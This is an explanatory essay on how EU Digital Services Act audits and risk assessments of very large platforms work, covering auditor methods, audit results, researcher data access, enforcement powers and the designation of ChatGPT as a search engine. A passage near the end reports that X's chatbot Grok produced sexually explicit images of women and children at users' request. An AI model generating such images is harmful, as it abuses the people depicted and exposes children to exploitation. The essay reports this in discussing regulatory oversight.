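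Auditors' methods varied widely. The ban on advertising to minors applies when a platform knows "with reasonable certainty" that a user is under 18. EY wrote that it had validated YouTube's classification of minors and adults "with reasonable accuracy", but gave no accuracy figure and did not describe the method. For Facebook and Instagram, EY accepted a definition that treats a user's stated age as reasonably certain. Under that definition, a platform could advertise to a child who claims to be 20 without breaching the ban.

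On sensitive data, EY noted that YouTube gives advertisers a fixed list of permitted targeting options. For Meta, EY pointed to the contractual responsibility of whoever controls a campaign's data. KPMG tested whether TikTok blocked advertisements containing forbidden keywords. None of these checks would reveal whether an advertiser could combine seemingly harmless interests to reach, for example, people with a particular illness.

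Solarova and colleagues conclude that differences between audit results may reflect the auditors' methods more than the platforms' compliance. They also report that TikTok received negative conclusions where KPMG admitted that its evidence was limited, while YouTube received positive ones based on claims with little documentation. If limited evidence was KPMG's only reason, a negative conclusion was arguably wrong, because the audit regulation reserves it for cases where the auditor is reasonably sure of a breach.

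The study covers only two audit firms and relies on the public versions of their reports, so some of the missing detail may be in confidential annexes. One of its 12 comparisons is also uneven, because for TikTok it cites KPMG's decision to withhold a conclusion on the general protection of minors, which is a separate duty from the advertising ban.

The researchers argue that conventional audits suit stable systems such as accounting software, but can capture an algorithm only at one moment. They propose adding "algorithmic audits", in which automated accounts imitate users and record how the live service responds. In their example, two groups of accounts have the same interests, but one group has stated ages of 14 to 17 and the other 18 to 25. Each account uses the service for up to an hour a day over 20 days. The auditor then counts the advertisements that match the account's interests.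 If the minors' accounts do not receive significantly fewer of these advertisements than the adults' accounts, the researchers would conclude that the platform is profiling minors.

Such a test would produce evidence that documents cannot, but this version needs improvement. A small experiment can miss a real difference, so having too little data would count against the platform. An advertisement may also match a user's interests without profiling, simply because it matches the video being shown. The researchers acknowledge that simulated users behave unnaturally, that the tests are technically demanding, and that many published audits of this kind are hard to replicate. They see the method as a supplement because it cannot examine governance or internal procedures.

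Auditors could use simulated accounts without a change in the law. The regulation already covers the whole audit period and mentions both data scraping and adversarial testing, so the limits that Solarova and colleagues describe come at least partly from how audit firms chose to work. An appointed auditor could also combine simulated accounts with internal data, which outside researchers usually can't access.

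### Results of the first two cycles

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) is the broadest comparison of results. KPMG audits platforms under the DSA, so it was partly summarising its own work and has an interest in presenting the system as effective. Auditors gave a negative overall opinion to 16 of 19 services in the first cycle and 19 of 23 in the second. Of the other four, Stripchat, a pornography site, received the only fully positive opinion, Snapchat's was "positive with comments", and Facebook and Instagram received no overall opinion because of open investigations.

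The conclusions on individual duties were much better. The positive share rose from 72% to 79%, "positive with comments" fell from 17% to 15%, and the negative share fell from 11% to 6%. These shares add up to 100%, so they appear to leave out duties on which the auditor reached no conclusion. Since auditors often withheld conclusions on the most disputed duties, the figures probably overstate the platforms' compliance. The second cycle also included four services that had not been audited before, so the two cycles do not cover the same group of services.

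Auditors reached no negative conclusions on recommender systems, compared with between 13% and 25% of conclusions on the various parts of Article 27 a year earlier. They still commented that many platforms said too little about how they weight different signals. The worst result for any duty was on notifying people promptly of decisions on their reports of illegal content and telling them how to appeal, where negative conclusions rose from 15% to 43%.

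Wikipedia went from no negative conclusions to the highest share of any service, perhaps partly because of how KPMG counted them. Wikipedia's auditor gave one conclusion for each article of the DSA, and KPMG applied that conclusion to every duty within the article, so one failure could count several times.

Sources differ even on the first-cycle totals. KPMG found that Wikipedia was the only service without a negative conclusion, whereas Zornetta's table shows 11 such services, including TikTok and YouTube. KPMG's count fits better with the 16 negative overall opinions, because each of those requires at least one negative conclusion. Zornetta may have classified some negative conclusions as "partly compliant", a category that the regulation does not use.

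Reports for the third cycle, which covers 2025–26, are due in late 2026. In Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, KPMG staff expected these audits to cover the code of conduct on disinformation for the first time, along with new rules on researchers' access to data. They also expected the Commission's July 2025 guidelines on protecting minors to influence the audits. Under the guidelines, a user's stated age is not sufficient on its own, which is close to the position FTI took against X in 2024. Although the guidelines are not binding, auditors can use them as a benchmark that the platforms did not write.

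## How should platforms' own risk assessments be scrutinised?

A platform writes its own risk assessment, and its auditor starts from that assessment. In her February 2024 interview with SNV, Lemoine argued that researchers, civil society and users would have to help check the results.

### Lemoine's case for outside scrutiny

Lemoine stressed that the Commission had given platforms no guidance on how to write their first assessments, in summer 2023. She expected each platform to define risk in its own way. She saw some value in that, because the assessments would show how platforms view their role in public life. But a platform's own account is weak evidence that its risks are low, and a platform that overlooks a risk will not try to reduce it.

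At the time of the interview, the Commission was consulting on draft guidelines about risks to elections, with comments due by 7 March 2024. Article 35(3) of the DSA lets it issue guidelines on mitigating specific risks, but Article 34 has no matching provision for guidelines on how to carry out the risk assessment. This was the gap Lemoine had in mind.

She also pointed out that platforms would have to write their second assessments, in summer 2024, before the public had seen the first. Platforms therefore could not respond to public criticism until the assessment due in 2025, two years after the duties began. The delay matters less for regulators, because a platform must keep the supporting documents for at least three years and give them to the Commission or its national regulator on request.

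Lemoine imagined academics, civil society and regulators comparing the assessments and working out good practice together. She expected the Commission to issue guidance eventually, perhaps after the second round. She also thought civil society should watch the Commission to make sure that it "doesn't go too far", since a regulator that steers platforms on disinformation has to weigh freedom of expression against other rights.

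### What auditors must examine

Articles 13 and 14 of the European Commission's audit regulation set out what an auditor must examine in the risk assessment and the mitigation measures. They answer part of Lemoine's concern, because they do not let the auditor stop at checking that an assessment exists. Under Article 13, the auditor must analyse:

- how the platform identified its risks, including those specific to a language or member state, and whether it did so appropriately;
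- how it judged the probability and severity of each risk;
- how it examined the factors listed in Article 34(2), such as its recommender systems;
- what sources it used, and whether it relied on scientific and technical evidence;
- whether and how it tested its assumptions with the groups that each risk affects most;
- how it decided which new features needed an assessment before launch.

The auditor must also test the internal controls over this process and evaluate how the platform's compliance officers and senior management took part in it. The auditor sees the confidential version of the risk assessment and the documents behind it.

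Article 14 requires a similar analysis of mitigation. Lemoine described the measures listed in Article 35 of the DSA as suggestions, and the wording ("may include, where applicable") supports her. But the auditor must check how the platform decided whether each of the 11 listed measures applied to its service, including the ones it did not use, so a platform needs a defensible reason for rejecting a measure. The auditor must also compare how the platform dealt with each risk before and after it introduced a measure.

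These questions indirectly guide platforms, since a company that knows what its auditor will ask can prepare the answers. They came too late for the first assessments, which platforms finished before the Commission adopted the regulation. They also rely on the word "appropriate", which the regulation does not define, so two auditors could ask every question on the list and still disagree about whether a platform had taken a risk seriously enough.

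Suppose, for example, that a video platform finds a risk that fake accounts will spread false information about election dates. It rates the risk as low because its moderators remove most such videos quickly, and it decides to put a warning label on the rest.

Under Article 13, the auditor would ask where the removal figure came from. If the platform measured it only in English and German, it is weak evidence of how removal would work during an election in Slovenia or Malta. The auditor would also check whether the platform had considered its recommender system, which might show a false video to many people before a moderator sees it. Election officials or local fact-checkers could tell the platform whether its assumptions were realistic.

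Under Article 14, the auditor would ask whether the label works. Comparing labelled and unlabelled videos during the same campaign would be a better test than a simple before-and-after comparison, which could mislead because interest in voting dates falls after election day whatever the platform does. The auditor would also ask why the platform had not changed its recommender system, which is one of the listed measures. If the label had little effect and the platform had no good reason for not changing the recommender system, the auditor would have grounds for a negative conclusion on Article 35.

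In the first round, auditors reached no conclusion on either duty for several of the services under investigation.

### Evidence from researchers

Lemoine expected vetted researchers to help both the Commission and the auditors, partly by spotting risks that platforms had missed. She thought a legal right to data was important because voluntary access had proved fragile. Platforms had closed research programmes, X was suing a group that had studied it (the Center for Countering Digital Hate), and US subcommittees were trying to subpoena disinformation researchers.

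Article 40 gives researchers two routes to platform data. In the first, a researcher applies to the national regulator in the country where the platform is established, which for many platforms is Ireland. Besides meeting the conditions on independence and funding, the researcher must belong to a research organisation, protect the data and promise to publish the results free of charge. Lemoine noted that "research organisation" is broader than "university" and can include civil society groups that do scientific research. If the application succeeds, the regulator sends the data request to the platform.

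The second route, in Article 40(12), covers data that anyone can see on the service, such as public posts and the number of shares or comments. Researchers do not need to belong to a research organisation or be vetted by a regulator, though they must meet the conditions on independence, funding, data security and need. This route is only for research that helps to detect and understand systemic risks, while the first route also covers research into whether mitigation measures work.

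An audience member from AlgorithmWatch asked Lemoine how to stop platforms from avoiding data requests by claiming that the data was a trade secret or did not exist. She hoped that regulators could act as arbitrators, a role the Act already gives them. A platform has 15 days to ask for a change to a request, and can do so only if it does not have access to the data or if sharing it would seriously endanger security or confidential information. It must propose an alternative, and the regulator then has 15 days to decide.

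Under that procedure, a regulator can weigh a platform's claim that data is a trade secret, but may find it hard to disprove a claim that a dataset does not exist. The public data inventory that Vermeulen welcomed in 2024 would help, because researchers could request datasets that the platform had already listed.

The detailed rules for the first route were still pending when Lemoine spoke, but the route is now in use. *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) reports that AlgorithmWatch has vetted access and is studying whether Google's AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries above search results, harm media pluralism by drawing readers away from news sites. Lemoine had hoped for this kind of question because it tests a risk named in Article 34 with evidence that the platform did not select.

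The audit regulation allows auditors to consider published work by vetted researchers, as appropriate, but does not require them to. They must, however, take account of the Board's reports and Commission guidance where these exist. An auditor that ignores a relevant study might struggle to show that its evidence was sufficient, but the rules do not require it to explain the omission. Research is therefore more likely to affect a platform through the Commission, which can use it as a reason to investigate.

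### Complaints from users

Article 53 also lets users complain to regulators about any breach of the DSA, so it is broader than the procedure for contesting the removal of a post. Lemoine called it "a very powerful tool" and mentioned that civil society organisations had filed a complaint about LinkedIn the day before. A user can ask a non-profit organisation to complain on their behalf if its statutes give it a legitimate interest in enforcing the DSA.

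A complaint under Article 53 has limits when it concerns a risk assessment, because only the Commission enforces the duty to assess risks. The user first complains to the national regulator, which assesses the complaint and passes it on "where appropriate". A national regulator that suspects a breach of the risk duties may then ask the Commission to look into it, and must give reasons. The complainant has a right to be heard and to receive information about the complaint, but Article 53 does not oblige the Commission to open a case.

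Complainants also see only the published version of a risk assessment, so they usually find it easier to show that a platform ignored a known harm than that its method was flawed. A complaint based on independent research would probably be harder to dismiss.

### Can the Commission force a platform to act?

Lemoine said that if a platform did not want to adopt a particular mitigation measure, the Commission "cannot force them to do it" and could "just issue a fine". She is largely right on the first point, but the second understates the Commission's powers. She thought the aim was to change platforms' practices through dialogue.

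If the European Commission suspects a breach, it sends the platform preliminary findings, which must explain what the Commission thinks the platform should do. If the Commission confirms the breach, Article 73 requires it to order the platform to take the measures needed to comply within a set period. It can also fine the platform.

A breach of the risk assessment or mitigation duties then triggers a further procedure under Article 75:

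1. The platform drafts an action plan with measures that are sufficient to end or remedy the breach. The plan must include an independent audit of how the platform carries out the other measures, and must name the auditor.
2. The European Board for Digital Services gives its opinion within a month.
3. The Commission has another month to decide whether the plan is sufficient.
4. If the Commission rejects the plan, or the platform carries it out poorly, the Commission can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover until the platform complies.

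A company with a yearly turnover of €36.5 billion has an average daily turnover of €100 million. It could face a one-off fine of up to €2.19 billion and a daily penalty of up to €5 million. A platform therefore could not just pay a fine and carry on as before.

The platform still makes the first proposal, which supports Lemoine's view that it chooses the measures. The Commission can keep rejecting plans it finds too weak, but Article 75 gives it no express power to write the plan itself. It is less clear whether the Commission could order one specific change under Article 73. Article 36, which covers crises, expressly leaves the choice of measures to the platform. Article 73 has no such sentence, which suggests that the Commission could be quite specific, at least where only one measure would end the breach. But under Article 73 the platform must also report which measures it "intends to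 take", which implies some choice.

The Commission can also order temporary measures in urgent cases and make a platform's promises legally binding. It can inspect premises, demand information from the platform's auditor and appoint its own experts and auditors. If a breach persists and causes serious harm, it can ask the national regulator to seek a court order that temporarily blocks the service. Such an order also requires a criminal offence that threatens people's life or safety, so a poor risk assessment alone is unlikely to lead to one.

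The action plan also gives the Commission some say over who audits the platform. Unlike in the yearly audit, it sees the auditor's name and proposed method in advance, and could object to either.

### The record since the first reports

After platforms published their first assessments in November 2024, regulators spent a year reviewing them to identify the most common risks, according to Scott's *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks* (2025). The result was the Board's first yearly report. Its main findings concerned mental health, the protection of minors and new technologies such as generative AI, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Digital Services Act report lays out landscape of systemic risks online*.

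This was the closest the authorities had come to the shared work on good practice that Lemoine wanted. Article 35(2) requires these reports to cover risks that platforms reported as well as risks that regulators found in other sources, break them down by member state where applicable, and set out best practices for mitigation. The critics who called the first report a descriptive compilation were therefore holding it to a demanding legal standard. A list of what platforms already do can help a newcomer, but a platform or its auditor cannot use it to judge which measures are good enough.

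The Board's second report and the Commission's 2025 guidelines on minors make child safety one of the areas where auditors have the most outside material. Risks to civic discourse are harder to audit because the harm is more disputed and much of the content is legal.

The Commission's 2026 fines against Temu and AliExpress have begun to fill the gap. In the first audit round, AliExpress's auditor gave no conclusion on the two duties that the Commission later fined the company for breaching. Both cases involved marketplaces, where an authority can buy a product and test whether it is illegal. These cases offer less help with Lemoine's harder example of elections, where the Commission would have to show that a platform had misjudged its effect on public debate.

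She had also warned that investigations have no deadline. She thought the Commission would want the strongest possible first case because the platform would probably appeal. This caution is reasonable, but it prolongs the period in which auditors may decline to give an opinion.

### Generative AI and the designation of ChatGPT

Around the start of 2024, AWO's Vermeulen and Lemoine wrote a post for a London School of Economics blog examining three ways the DSA could apply to generative AI, including chatbots.

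A chatbot might count as a hosting service under the DSA because it stores its users' prompts, but most chatbots would not qualify as very large platforms, since they do not spread users' content to the public. A chatbot might also count as a search engine if it draws on current web pages, as ChatGPT and Google's Bard had begun to do. Or it might be part of a service that the DSA already covers. AWO thought Bing Chat could be either an integral part of the Bing search engine, with all of Bing's duties, or a "related system", which Bing would only have to include in its risk assessment and mitigation. Snapchat's My AI, by contrast, sat inside private messaging, which the DSA's rules for online platforms do not cover.

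The European Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine, announcing the decision on 31 August 2026 in *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. OpenAI had earlier reported 120.4 million monthly users of ChatGPT's search feature in the EU, according to Digital Watch's *EU considers classifying ChatGPT as a search engine under the DSA*. The figure had risen to 159.1 million by the time of the designation. Both figures are far above the threshold for designation.

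Many conversations with ChatGPT involve no web search, and it is not yet clear how far the new duties cover them. Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for treating the chat function as a "related system" under Article 34, which would require OpenAI to assess its risks too. They add that even if the duties were read more narrowly, an assessment would reveal a lot, because the model's design and training affect which sources ChatGPT selects, ranks and cites. They want the assessment to cover how those choices affect news publishers.

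The second argument is the safer one. OpenAI can hardly assess the search answers without examining the model that writes them. But some risks, such as a teenager's emotional dependence on a chatbot, arise mainly in ordinary conversation, and OpenAI could argue that these fall outside a search engine's duties. By the reasoning Vermeulen and Lemoine applied to Bing Chat, even a "related system" would come only under the risk assessment and mitigation duties. Researchers might still get data about such a system, because Article 40 covers research into any systemic risk under Article 34.

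X's chatbot, Grok, may provide an earlier test. *Digital Services Act as AI governance* (Yaşar, January 2026) discussed whether the systemic risk rules apply to Grok, after reports that it had produced thousands of sexually explicit images of women and children at users' request. The Commission has since opened proceedings that cover Grok's integration into X. The central question, according to MediaLaws' *The Commission Moves on Grok*, is whether X properly assessed and mitigated the risks of deploying Grok in the EU. The investigation was still open when the Commission designated ChatGPT, according to The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026). Platforms must assess high-impact features before launch, so the timing of X's assessment could matter as much as its content.

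According to a recital in the audit regulation, an auditor examining an application based on a large language model should first assess the provider's controls and then choose tests that reflect how robust those controls are. If a chatbot provider's controls were weak, the auditor would need to test the chatbot's answers directly.

OpenAI must complete its first risk assessment by January 2027, when the audit period also begins. Its auditor then has up to a year to finish the report, and OpenAI has three more months to publish it along with the assessment. The public may therefore have to wait until spring 2028 to read how OpenAI judged ChatGPT's risks. Researchers can start requesting data in January 2027.
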